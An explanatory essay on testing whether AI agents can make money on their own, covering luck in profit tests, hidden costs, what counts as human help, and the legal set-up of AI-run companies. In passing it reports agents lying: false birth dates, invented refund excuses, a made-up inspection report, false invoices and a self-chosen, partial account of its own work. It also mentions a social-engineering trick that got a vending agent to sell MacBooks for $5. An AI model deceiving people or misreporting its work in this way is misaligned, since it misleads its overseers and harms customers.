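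With these changes, profit can support a narrower claim. If an agent makes an honest profit in several unrelated businesses that its developer could not prepare it for, and does about as well as capable people in the same conditions, it very probably has broad commercial ability. It may still be poor at teaching or scientific research, so this is far from proof of general intelligence. If the people make money and the agent doesn't, the agent probably lacks some ability that they have, and separate tests of memory, planning and so on might show which. If the people lose money too, the result is better evidence about the market than about the agent.

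## Luck, costs and comparison groups in a profit test

A rule against gambling doesn't remove luck from a profit test, because the success of any new product depends partly on luck. It therefore helps to know how often an agent with no skill would pass.

### How often a gambler would pass

Suppose an agent starts with $100,000, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow. A bet is fair if the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, like a $100 bet on a coin toss that pays back $200 for heads and nothing for tails. Since each bet leaves the agent's average wealth unchanged, the agent would finish with about $100,000 on average over thousands of games, whatever its strategy.

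If *p* is the agent's chance of finishing with at least $1 million, its average final wealth must be at least *p* × $1,000,000, because it cannot borrow and so cannot finish with less than nothing. That average is $100,000, so *p* cannot exceed 10%.

The agent can get a 10% chance of reaching $1 million by making a single fair bet that pays back ten times the stake. It cannot improve that chance by making many small bets, raising its stakes after a loss or stopping as soon as it gets there. The mathematician Jean Ville proved a general version of this in 1939 and called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake by any number C is at most 1 in C, and it is lower with bets that lose money on average, like those in a casino.

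The ban on borrowing is essential. An agent with $100,000 that borrows $800,000 can bet $900,000 on one coin toss. It then has a 50% chance of ending up with $1 million after repaying the loan. Otherwise it has nothing and owes $800,000. The assumption of fair bets matters less in a short test. Shares tend to rise, but an average return of 5% during the test would only raise the limit from 10% to 10.5%.

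Statisticians can also treat a gambler's winnings as evidence that the game was not fair. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains that in a fair game, a gambler has at most a 5% chance of growing a stake twentyfold. Many scientists use 5% as their threshold for rejecting luck as an explanation, and by that standard Suleyman's test should require an AI to turn its $100,000 into $2 million.

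### What a pass is worth as evidence

How strongly a pass points to skill also depends on how often a capable agent would pass. Nobody knows this, but suppose the figure is 40%. A capable agent is then four times as likely to pass as a gambler, whose chance is 10%. One pass therefore favours skill over gambling by 4 to 1, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Two passes out of two give a ratio of (0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1), or 16 to 1. One pass and one failure give (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.7 to 1.

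A sceptic who began by thinking that gambling was 20 times as likely as skill would still think gambling slightly more likely, by 20 to 16, after seeing 16-to-1 evidence for skill. The 16-to-1 figure assumes that luck in one test was independent of luck in the other. If the agent passed both by holding the same cryptocurrency during the same boom, the second pass adds very little evidence of skill.

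These ratios are only valid if the developer reports every attempt. Each gambler has a 90% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With thirty gamblers it is 96%. With ten capable agents it is 99%. So if a developer privately runs ten agents and announces that one of them passed, that result is only about 1.5 times as likely with capable agents as with gamblers.

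Testers can account for luck by announcing the number of attempts in advance and publishing all the results. In a test that gave ten agents $100,000 each, four or more would pass only about 1% of the time if they were gambling, and 62% of the time if they were capable. Such a test would be convincing, but it would put $1 million at risk.

Selective reporting can hide successes too. Most founders of online shops would gladly publicize an AI that made them rich, but traders have a good reason to keep a profitable method secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, predicted that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while" (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The public record may therefore understate how well AI trading works.

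### Why the average of a few runs misleads

The returns from risky ventures are usually skewed, with most attempts losing money and a few making a great deal. Gamblers who each stake $100,000 on a one-in-ten chance of $1 million will finish with $100,000 on average. But a tester who watches only three of them has a 73% chance of seeing all three lose everything, for an average of zero. If one wins, the average is $333,333, so no possible result of three runs is close to the true average.

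One bad result can also distort an average. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Claude's five businesses lost an average of $203, while the median, or middle, loss was $134. The average was higher because Andon Labs recorded a loss of $503 for one business. The median is less affected by extremes, but it can hide the successes a tester is looking for. If agents pass 40% of the time and otherwise lose everything, the median agent ends up with nothing. Since either figure can mislead, it is best to publish every result.

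Many published rankings rest on differences too small to mean much. In Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5 finished about $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on average over five runs. Andon Labs gives margins of error of about $2,100 and $1,200 on those averages, so the order could easily change in a rerun.

Resampling the results gives an estimate of how easily luck could change a ranking. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), researchers had six models forecast a football tournament of 104 matches. Claude came first with 897 points and GLM last with 813. The researchers then drew matches at random from the tournament, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. They did this 10,000 times, and Claude came first in only 53.6% of the redrawn tournaments.

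### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest of this kind with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, which began in October 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange for 17 days without human intervention. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the latest prices, other market figures and the state of its account every two or three minutes. It could then bet that one of six cryptocurrencies would rise or fall, or it could keep or close an existing bet. All the models had the same instructions and data, and none saw news or a record of its own past decisions.

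The models could also use leverage, which let them take positions much larger than the money in their accounts. At one point Claude Sonnet 4.5 held a Bitcoin position of about $69,000 with an account worth $12,300. A 2.6% rise in the price had earned it $1,756 on paper. Leverage makes a contest more exciting and its results noisier, because small price movements can double or empty an account.

Around October 27, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 had more than doubled their money, but then the market turned. The final results in the table come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest.

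| Model | Final balance, from ForkLog | Return, from Sina |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −62.7% |

The two sources agree on the winners but differ on the size of the losses and on whether Gemini or Grok came fourth. They may have recorded the balances at different times. In both, the six models together lost nearly 30% of their money.

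Qwen's victory is very weak evidence of skill. By Ville's theorem, a gambler making fair bets could have up to an 82% chance of turning $10,000 into $12,231. Halfway through the contest, when the leaders' gains were much larger, Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, wrote a program that traded the same coins at random with similar leverage. It did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. But the contest had six models, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do that well is 47%. The true figure is probably lower, since traders in the same coins tend to win and lose together. After the final results, Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random.

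Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck, and it had already seen the rankings change between trial runs. It gave more weight to the models' habits, which seemed more consistent. For example, Claude rarely bet that prices would fall, while Qwen placed the largest bets and reported the most confidence, whether or not it was making money.

Some of those habits did not last into Nof1's second contest, Season 1.5, which ran from November 20 to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares in four parallel competitions. Each model had $10,000 in each competition. One competition forced the models to trade defensively, another allowed very high leverage, and a third let them see how their rivals were doing. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the $320,000. Qwen had won the first season with 43 trades, but it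 made 1,418 in one of these competitions.

Sina reported that the new winner, Grok 4.20, gained 34.6% in the competition where it had information about its rivals, but 12.1% over all four competitions. Quoting the 34.6% figure means picking the best of 32 results. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans longer contests and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, which should make the results much more informative.

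Other contests follow the same pattern. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, according to ThinkAdvisor. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made a profit in only two. A reader who saw only the winners would think that AI could trade well in all 11.

### What to subtract from the profit

Even a profit that isn't due to luck may be smaller than it looks, because a money test can leave out much of what the operator spent. The most obvious omission is token cost, the charge for the text the model reads and writes. In the Bottleneck Labs trial of seven models, this came to nearly eight times what the agents spent on their businesses. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the losses in Make Me a Million-Bench do not include token cost. A developer that runs its own model should charge the agent the public price, or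 a company with spare computers will seem to have an agent that is better at running a business.

Engineers also do a lot of work before a trial begins. In Nof1's early tests, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. The engineers rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer and larger trades, each with an exit plan. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that models need a sophisticated system of software and data around them "to even give them a chance". Even a single sentence in the instructions can change how a model invests. When Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, told one model to keep 30% of its money in cash when markets were uncertain or investors were nervous, its holdings of shares fell by 30 percentage points. If a rule like that protects an agent from losses in a crash, the person who wrote it deserves part of the credit.

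People also often help during a trial, by unpacking a delivery or fixing a broken login, and their time is a cost even when it is unpaid. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a sensible arrangement for its vending machines, in which the agents could ask the company to place orders or restock the machines for a fee. The agent then has to decide whether the help is worth paying for, as a human owner would.

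Free publicity is harder to price. Posts about Alpha Arena and related experiments have had more than 50 million views, according to Sina. That attention doesn't help a trader, but even a small share could keep a shop in business. Still, charging an agent for all publicity would be unfair, since finding customers is part of the job. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, Qwen 3.8 persuaded a programmer to recommend its service on X in return for a free report. A profit test should let an agent keep the benefit of publicity it earns this way, and charge it for attention it gets only because it is in an experiment.

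Money that comes from the agent or its operator, even through somebody else, should not count as sales. Bottleneck Labs excluded $5 that Grok had paid itself. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the company's earlier trial with an iPhone app, in which the agent spent $99.50 recruiting 50 testers and offered them an incentive to buy the app.

A smaller version of the desk lamp business shows the effect of these rules. Suppose an agent sells 1,000 lamps in 90 days at $40 each. Manufacturing, shipping and marketplace charges come to $20 per lamp, and advertising costs $5,000. The model costs $133 a day, the average in the Bottleneck Labs trial. An engineer spends 40 hours on the set-up at $100 an hour, and an assistant helps for half an hour a day at $30 an hour. A newspaper article about the experiment brings in 200 of the customers. The other 800 cost $6.25 each in advertising, so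 the article is worth about $1,250.

| Item | Amount | Profit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Manufacturing, shipping and marketplace charges | −$20,000 | $20,000 |
| Advertising | −$5,000 | $15,000 |
| Running the model | −$12,000 | $3,000 |
| Set-up by an engineer | −$4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Unpaid help | −$1,350 | −$2,350 |
| Free publicity | −$1,250 | −$3,600 |

The agent's bank account shows a profit of $15,000, but the experiment as a whole lost $3,600. The loss depends partly on the choice to charge the full $4,000 cost of the engineer's work to this one business. If the operator used the same set-up for 20 similar businesses, each would bear only $200 of that cost, and this one would make a $200 profit.

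It therefore makes sense to report the profit both before and after these costs. The $15,000 profit is better evidence of whether the agent can run a shop, although it includes what the helpers and the newspaper contributed. The final loss of $3,600 is better evidence of whether anyone would want to pay for such an agent. If the price of the model halved, that loss would become a profit of $2,400 without the agent getting any better at selling lamps.

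### What to compare the agent with

The easiest comparison is with an agent that does nothing. It would have beaten four of the six models in Alpha Arena's first season, 26 of the 32 results in Season 1.5, and all fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, where the winning agent sold nothing. This comparison is unfair in a three-day trial, but an agent that does no better than doing nothing over six months or more has not shown that it can make money.

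A passive investment is a harder standard in most years, and the right one for an agent that trades. In the four-week trial by Yu and colleagues, Qwen gained 3.7% while Bitcoin gained 11.6%. Wang made a more thorough comparison by having six small and mid-size models trade US shares in simulations of three past periods. In the 2026 period, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 12.1%, and no model averaged more than 8.1%. In 2022, when the fund lost 18.6%, each of the six models either lost less or made a small gain.

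The models got that result by keeping more than half their money in cash, which doesn't show skill. A fair comparison has to allow for how much risk an agent took. Wang did this by calculating what each agent would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to certain types of share, such as fast-growing companies. The rest of the agent's return is called alpha, and it might be due to good choices. None of the 91 runs had an alpha that was clearly different from zero. A single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to meet that standard, so this alone doesn't prove that every agent lacked skill. But the average alpha over all the runs was −2.3%, which makes it unlikely that the agents as a group had much skill.

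Wang also replaced each share an agent traded with a random one from the same industry, and the agents' decisions did about as well as the random ones. Runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A simple rule that followed price trends gained 19.0% that year, more than any of the models. A test with real shops could include a similar comparison, such as a standard website that sells whatever is already popular.

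For a business, the most informative comparison is with human founders who get the same stake, time and tools. It would be best to have two groups of founders, only one of which may use a language model. Comparing the agent with that group would measure what a person adds to the AI. Comparing it with the other would measure whether the AI can replace a founder who works without such tools, though ordinary founders now have them. It would be unfair to charge the agent for its tokens but count the founders' time as free. A founder who made the same $15,000 from lamps, working eight hours a day for 90 days at $30 an hour, would cost $21,600 in wages and show a loss of $6,600.

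The experimenters also need several founders, since people have lucky and unlucky runs too. They shouldn't recruit only people who have already built successful companies. Such people may be very able, but some were just lucky, and they aren't typical of people who start businesses. An estimate of what a person could do is a poor substitute for a real trial. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly four times the best model's average, but most people who tried it might make far less.

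## What counts as working without human help

Human founders have help too. Someone who opens a lamp shop uses a bank, probably an accountant, and perhaps an assistant who unpacks the boxes, but people still consider the founder to be running the shop. Denying an agent all help would hold it to a standard that people don't meet, though a test that allowed any help might measure the helpers' work rather than the agent's. Suleyman would let a human "approve various points" but doesn't say which.

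### Five kinds of help

It is easier to define autonomy by the kind of help an agent gets than by the amount.

| Kind of help | Example | Should a fair test allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal formalities | Signing a lease or opening a bank account | Yes |
| Physical labour | Unpacking boxes and stocking shelves | Yes, at a normal wage |
| Information any customer or supplier would give | A delivery time or a complaint | Yes, free of charge |
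| Decisions | Choosing a product or setting a price | No |
| Rescue from mistakes | Cancelling a ruinous order | Only to prevent harm, and it counts against the agent |

An AI agent needs a human proxy for legal formalities, meaning a person or company that signs, owns, pays or acts in law on its behalf, because the law doesn't let an AI do these things in its own name. If an agent fails for lack of a signature, the failure reflects the law rather than the agent's ability. But the proxy should not choose the terms. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a sensible arrangement for an online business whose AI operator has 60 days to turn $100 into $10,000 of revenue. A human opened the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and took no further part.

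Agents also need people to do physical work. Petersson says that AI agents run Andon Labs' shops and cafés with no human decision-makers, but the agents still employ people for tasks they cannot do themselves (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Human managers buy labour too, so an agent that does this can still count as working without human help, as long as it pays for the labour.

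Giving an agent ordinary information should not count as human help. The information is less of an advantage than it seems, because the agent still has to act on it. In the office shop described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a customer pointed out that the agent was charging $3 for a drink that employees could take free from the fridge next to the shop, but the agent kept charging for it.

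The test is about decisions, so the agent has to make them. It could still pay a lawyer or a designer for advice, as a human owner would, if it recognised the need and chose the adviser itself. But there has to be a limit, because an agent that hired an experienced shop manager and did whatever she recommended would have shown little more than that it could choose a manager.

Rescue is the hardest kind of help to recognise because it can look like ordinary information. Anthropic reports that in the second phase of the office trial, two agents were about to agree a fixed price for a large quantity of onions to be bought months later. They cancelled the plan after a member of staff told them that an American law, the Onion Futures Act of 1958, bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. But an ordinary shop would be very lucky to hear about it in time,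 whereas a customer would tell any shop that its coffee was cold, so it is probably fairer to call the warning a rescue.

Experimenters have to be able to step in, because they cannot let an agent break the law to keep a test free of human help. If they do step in, they should score the agent as though nobody had intervened.

### The substitution check

Real cases often mix several kinds of help. One can test what the helper contributed by asking whether the outcome would change if a competent stranger who only followed instructions took their place. If it would, the helper probably supplied judgement. Otherwise, the helper supplied physical labour or a signature, and the agent deserves the credit for the result. The replacement has to be competent so that the agent isn't blamed for the helper's mistakes, and a stranger so that they don't step in out of loyalty to the experiment.

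If an agent running a shop orders 60 lamps and asks an assistant to put them on the shelves, the help does not count against the agent, because any competent stranger would do the same. But if the assistant notices that the blue lamps sell better near the door and moves them there without asking, she has made a decision that the agent should not get credit for.

A shop worker who ignores an agent's mistaken instruction is giving it human help. Suppose the agent tells her to mark the $40 lamps at $4, but she leaves the price alone and the shop sells 30 that day. A worker who only followed instructions would have changed the labels, and the shop would have taken $1,080 less for the same lamps. Good employees protect human managers from their mistakes too, so if the test compares the agent with human managers, their staff should have the same instructions about when to object. But the extra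 $1,080 is not evidence that an agent can run a shop without such staff.

Suppose the shop loses money for a month and an engineer adds a rule to the agent's instructions against selling anything below cost. The agent didn't ask for the rule, so a stranger who only followed the agent's instructions would not have added it. If the shop then makes a profit, the engineer deserves part of the credit. The tester should treat the rewritten agent as a new entrant with a new starting balance, and publish both results. Otherwise engineers could keep rewriting the instructions until one version made a profit by luck. If the agent had diagnosed the problem and specified the tool it needed, an engineer who built the tool would be acting much more like that stranger.

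The check also works for approvals. Fortune (2026) describes a system in which an agent has to wait for a person to press "approve" or "reject" before it sends an email or deletes a file. Human juniors often work under similar supervision, so this doesn't by itself make an agent less autonomous than they are. If the supervisor approves everything, a stranger could have pressed the button, but each rejection needs a closer look. In one of Andon Labs' vending trials, people impersonated a staff member and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The company lost nothing, because a human still had to place the final order.

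Headlines can leave out this kind of help. In August 2026 Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, "fired" a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

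Andon Labs is the legal employer, so carrying out the dismissal was mostly a formality. The reminder was more than that, because a stranger who only followed Luna's instructions would have gone on waiting to be told to dismiss the worker, who would probably have kept the job longer.

The check is still a thought experiment, and people may disagree about what the stranger would do. Testers can reduce this disagreement by using real strangers. *Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100* (2026) recounts how Jackson Greathouse Falls gave GPT-4 $100 in 2023 and acted as its "human liaison", carrying out its plans for making money. But he had started the experiment and was describing it to a large audience, so he had reason to want it to work. A temporary worker who didn't know the purpose of the test would be better. Rentahuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical tasks, could supply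 one.

### The intervention log

The check is useful only if testers know what the helpers did. They therefore need an intervention log, which records who acted, why, for how long, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The three cases from the lamp shop might look like this:

| Who acted | What they did and why | Time | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | Put out 60 lamps because the agent asked | 2 hours | The agent would have found another assistant |
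| Shop assistant | Kept a price at $40 because $4 looked like a mistake | 1 minute | The shop would have lost $1,080 that day, unless the agent noticed |
| Engineer | Added a rule against selling below cost because the shop was losing money | 30 minutes | The shop would have kept losing money, though nobody knows how much |

The time column is useful for calculating what the help cost, but it is a poor guide to how much the help mattered. The assistant spent two hours on work anyone could have done and one minute saving the agent from an expensive mistake. A claim that humans spent only ten minutes a week on a business therefore means little without the reasons they stepped in.

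The last column is a guess, so someone with no stake in the result should fill it in before the final profit is known. Testers can then publish the profit with and without the rescues. If the lamp shop made $15,000, the profit without the rescues would be $13,920.

Sometimes no adjustment for human help makes sense. One of Andon Labs' vending agents held a "happy hour" and offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. After a customer questioned whether the offer was viable, the agent asked the company for guidance and cancelled orders. A tester should record that business as bankrupt on the day of the sale, whatever it earned later.

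The agent should not be the only one keeping the log. When Petersson asked another vending agent for a safety inspection report that didn't exist, it invented one with a date and findings. Even an honest agent cannot record help it doesn't know about, such as a worker quietly ignoring its instructions. The AI behind Running Unattended publishes a log of its decisions, spending and mistakes, and admits there that it could not report its own failure to run. It would be better for software to save every message and approval, and for each helper to write an entry the same day.

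Luna's reply to a request for such records illustrates the difference. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent lists decisions it made without approval, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing staff schedules. It also describes asking "the Board" for help with broken tools, and argues that full autonomy matters less than whether it owns the outcome. These examples are informative, but the agent chose them and could have left out every occasion when somebody stepped in. Luna also doesn't own the outcome in the usual sense, since Andon Labs signed the lease and put up the money.

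### Help built in before the start

A log that begins on the first day of trading leaves out the help that engineers built into the agent. After the office shop lost money in its first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs rewrote the agent's instructions and moved it to newer models. They also gave it software for tracking customers, a display of what it had paid for each item, and a second agent as its chief executive.

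The shop did much better, but so much had changed that it is hard to know which changes caused the improvement. Anthropic thought that one of the most effective was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. It suspected that the shop might have started making money in spite of its new chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

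Whether this kind of help should count as the AI's own work depends on the purpose of the test. A human shopkeeper also works with a till, a calendar and perhaps a handbook that somebody else wrote. A company that wants to buy an AI shopkeeper has no reason to care whether the model or the handbook prevents a bad sale, so the whole system should get the credit. But if the test is meant to show how general the model's ability is, it matters what the engineers added. A browser or a calendar would help in almost any business, but a list of the best-selling lamps, or a rule written after the agent made a particular mistake, contains commercial judgement that the model may lack.

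Supervising agents are part of the AI, so their advice isn't human help, though the tester should include their token cost. Engineers still write these agents' instructions. Some supervising agents mainly alert people. Andon Labs used one group to watch its vending agents and report misconduct, and anything the staff did in response would belong in the log.

An agent can have a lot of help even when its instructions are short. Bottleneck Labs told the agent in its iPhone app trial only to "Grow this business as much as possible, now", but the agent began with a finished app, 61 users, a bank account and a computer. Testers should publish everything they provide and leave it unchanged until the trial ends. They could also run the same model with only basic tools, and different models with the full set-up. If every model does well with the full set-up and badly without it, most of the credit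 probably belongs to the engineers who built the set-up.

### False statements and passivity

The rules on help also affect how agents behave. Suppose a website requires the date of birth of the person opening an account. An agent has none, and if the test forbids all help, it cannot ask its human proxy for theirs, so it can only give up on the website or invent a date. A tester who looks only at profit will then favour the agent that lies. Faisal reports that in Make Me a Million-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon did tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered a false birth date, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do.

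Agents can make false statements under other kinds of pressure too. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the deadline for claims had passed. Software intercepted their messages and simulated the replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the customer could not complete a bank's identity checks, including that she was abroad. This suggests that some models will lie when the truth would get in the way of their task. It is not evidence that banning agents from asking for help causes lying, because the experiment didn't compare agents that could ask for help with agents that couldn't.

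If agents may ask for help whenever they like, they can pass the difficult work to people and wait. GPT-6.2 Astra, which won Make Me a Million-Bench without making a sale, filed 21 requests for help. The requests may not be the reason it sold nothing, and agents can be passive without asking for anything. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial of seven models, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

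Tests should not penalise every question an AI asks, because an employer would usually prefer a question to a confident guess. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to findings reprinted by CFA UK, a professional body for investors.

A better rule is to treat requests according to the kind of help they involve. The proxy should handle legal formalities truthfully and without charge, so that an agent gains nothing by inventing a birth date. A deliberate false statement should disqualify the agent, whatever its profit. Physical work should cost money, as it did in Andon Labs' vending trials. Questions should mostly be free, as the instructions for the office shop allowed, but the helper should not make the agent's decisions. If the agent asks "What should I charge for this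 lamp?", the helper should reply that the agent has to decide.

The helpers could also take a fixed time to reply, perhaps four hours, as a bank or a lawyer might. An agent that spent those hours improving its advertisements would have an advantage over one that did nothing while it waited.

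## Contracts, bank accounts and legal status for an AI business

Suppose Ruth, who lives in the United States, is the human proxy for the lamp business in the earlier example. She provides the money and leaves every business decision to an agent. The agent will sell lamps through an online marketplace and from a small showroom. It can do nearly all the paperwork, but the law requires a human at several steps.

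### What a company has that an AI lacks

Legal personhood is the capacity to have legal rights and duties. Humans are the clearest example, but *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that corporations can also own property, sign contracts and be liable for harm, although they can't vote. The law professor Shawn Bayern uses a deliberately minimal definition in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He counts something as a legal person if the law recognises it enough to let it perform basic legal functions, such as entering a contract, owning property, suing or being sued, even if it isn't intelligent or conscious.

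A company is a legal person, but it can't think, so people normally make its decisions and sign its contracts. An AI agent can choose a lamp and negotiate the price, but it can't own the lamp or owe the manufacturer money. In Ruth's business, the agent will make the decisions, and a company will own the lamps and owe the debts.

### The company and its tax number

Ruth will probably form a limited liability company (LLC). Its owners are called members, and they normally risk only the money they put in. To create an LLC, somebody files a short form with a state government and pays a fee. Delaware doesn't require the owners' names on the form, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the country to report their owners. The agent could fill in the form, but it can't be the member, because a member has to be a person. The UK is stricter. Every company there needs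 at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity.

The company also needs an employer identification number for tax, and banks usually ask for it too. The application has to name a "responsible party", an individual who controls the company and its money. Ruth would normally give her own Social Security number. In the UK, the tax authority automatically sends each new company a reference number.

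### The bank account

Know-your-customer rules legally require banks to establish who opens, owns and controls an account. The rules are mainly meant to stop criminals from hiding behind companies, though they may also limit the misuse of AI agents. When a company becomes a customer, a US Treasury rule requires the bank to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. British and EU banks also look for the human owners, but if they cannot find any, they can treat a senior manager as the owner.

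The American rule fits an AI-run company awkwardly because the bank needs the name of a human who manages the business, and in practice the agent manages it. Ruth therefore has to name herself, even if she never makes a business decision. Her answer wouldn't be false, because as the only member she can replace the agent or close the shop at any time.

In April 2026 Meow, a financial technology company in San Francisco, began letting AI agents open business bank accounts. According to *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), a user can tell Claude or ChatGPT to apply for an account, complete the know-your-customer checks, issue cards and send invoices. In May, Meow's chief executive announced that an agent could also form the company, in any US state, during the same conversation (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business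 Bank Account*). The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026) reports that the agent can also obtain the company's tax number.

Meow has automated the application, but neither of its announcements specifies whose identity it checks. The Treasury rule requires a human, and an agent has no passport or date of birth, so the person Meow identifies must be whoever owns or controls the company applying, which for Ruth's shop is Ruth.

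The agent isn't liable for anything either. The company owes whatever the agent spends on its behalf, and Ruth could lose the money she put in. She would also have to pay any debt she had personally guaranteed, and she could be liable for a fraud she took part in. If a stranger had paid one of Qwen 3.8's false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs trial, they would have had to reclaim the money from the people or company behind the agent, because Qwen owned nothing.

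Arvanaghi suggests that users can give each agent its own company and account, so that one failure does less damage to the rest. This is a normal use of limited liability, but an American court may make the owner pay if, for example, she deliberately left the company without enough money to meet likely claims.

By default, Meow's agents can't move money without the user's approval, which the user can give by text message. The user can also switch on transfers or card payments and set daily limits.

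Other companies have focused on payments. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay, a payment protocol from PayPal and Google, and projects at Visa and Stripe. Stripe's project can settle payments between agents in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. These services help an agent pay for things, while Meow also lets it open and run a bank account.

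An agent can avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, because software can create a wallet without proving anyone's identity. The Miami Herald reports that one payment protocol, x402, had nearly 500,000 active AI wallets by early 2026. But Ruth's landlord will probably want dollars, and American exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars, like banks, have to identify their customers.

### Contracts that software can make

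Before the agent can sell on a marketplace, it has to accept the terms of service, which it can do by clicking "I agree" even if Ruth never reads them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or respond to transactions without a person reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says that 49 states have adopted it, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. Under the Massachusetts version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knows about it.

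The federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* of 2000 has a similar rule. Nobody can reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Here that person is Ruth's company, and the agent that formed the contract is not a party to it.

Suppose the agent orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100. The uniform act's drafters regarded such software as a tool, and people are generally responsible for what their tools do. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition if necessary. A newer model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, is more explicit. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose,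 even if the outcome is unexpected. The company would therefore probably have to pay for all 1,000 lamps.

Ordinary defences still apply. If the agent offers a $40 lamp for $4 and the buyer must have known the price was a mistake, a court may refuse to enforce the sale. English law has no equivalent statute on electronic agents, so a court there would apply general contract law, probably with much the same result.

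The marketplace also has to find out who the seller is. US law requires it to verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of anyone who makes at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. The lamp shop, with 1,000 sales in 90 days, would soon meet both thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smaller marketplaces to obtain an identity document or an electronic equivalent before any business can start selling.

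Most US states require a lease of more than a year to be in writing and signed, but an electronic signature is enough. With Ruth's permission, the agent could sign the showroom lease for the company. The landlord may still want her personal guarantee, because a new company has few assets. In England, a lease of more than three years has to be a deed. A company with only one director can execute a deed by having the director sign in front of a witness, so the agent could not execute the deed alone.

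### Staff, taxes and lawsuits

The agent can choose an assistant for the shop, but a human has to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have examined the documents proving she may work in the United States and that the documents appear genuine. EU law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them, such as a dismissal. When Luna, the AI manager in San Francisco, recommended dismissing a worker, people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision. In the EU, the law could require such a review.

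The human owner's role is especially clear in tax law. Unless Ruth chooses otherwise, the US government ignores her one-member company when it calculates income tax and treats the shop's profit as hers. If the shop makes a taxable profit of $15,000, she reports $15,000 on her own tax return, even if she leaves it all in the company's account. She may also be personally liable if she deliberately fails to hand over the tax withheld from the assistant's wages. A British limited company, by contrast, pays corporation tax on its own profit, and its owner pays tax when she takes money out.

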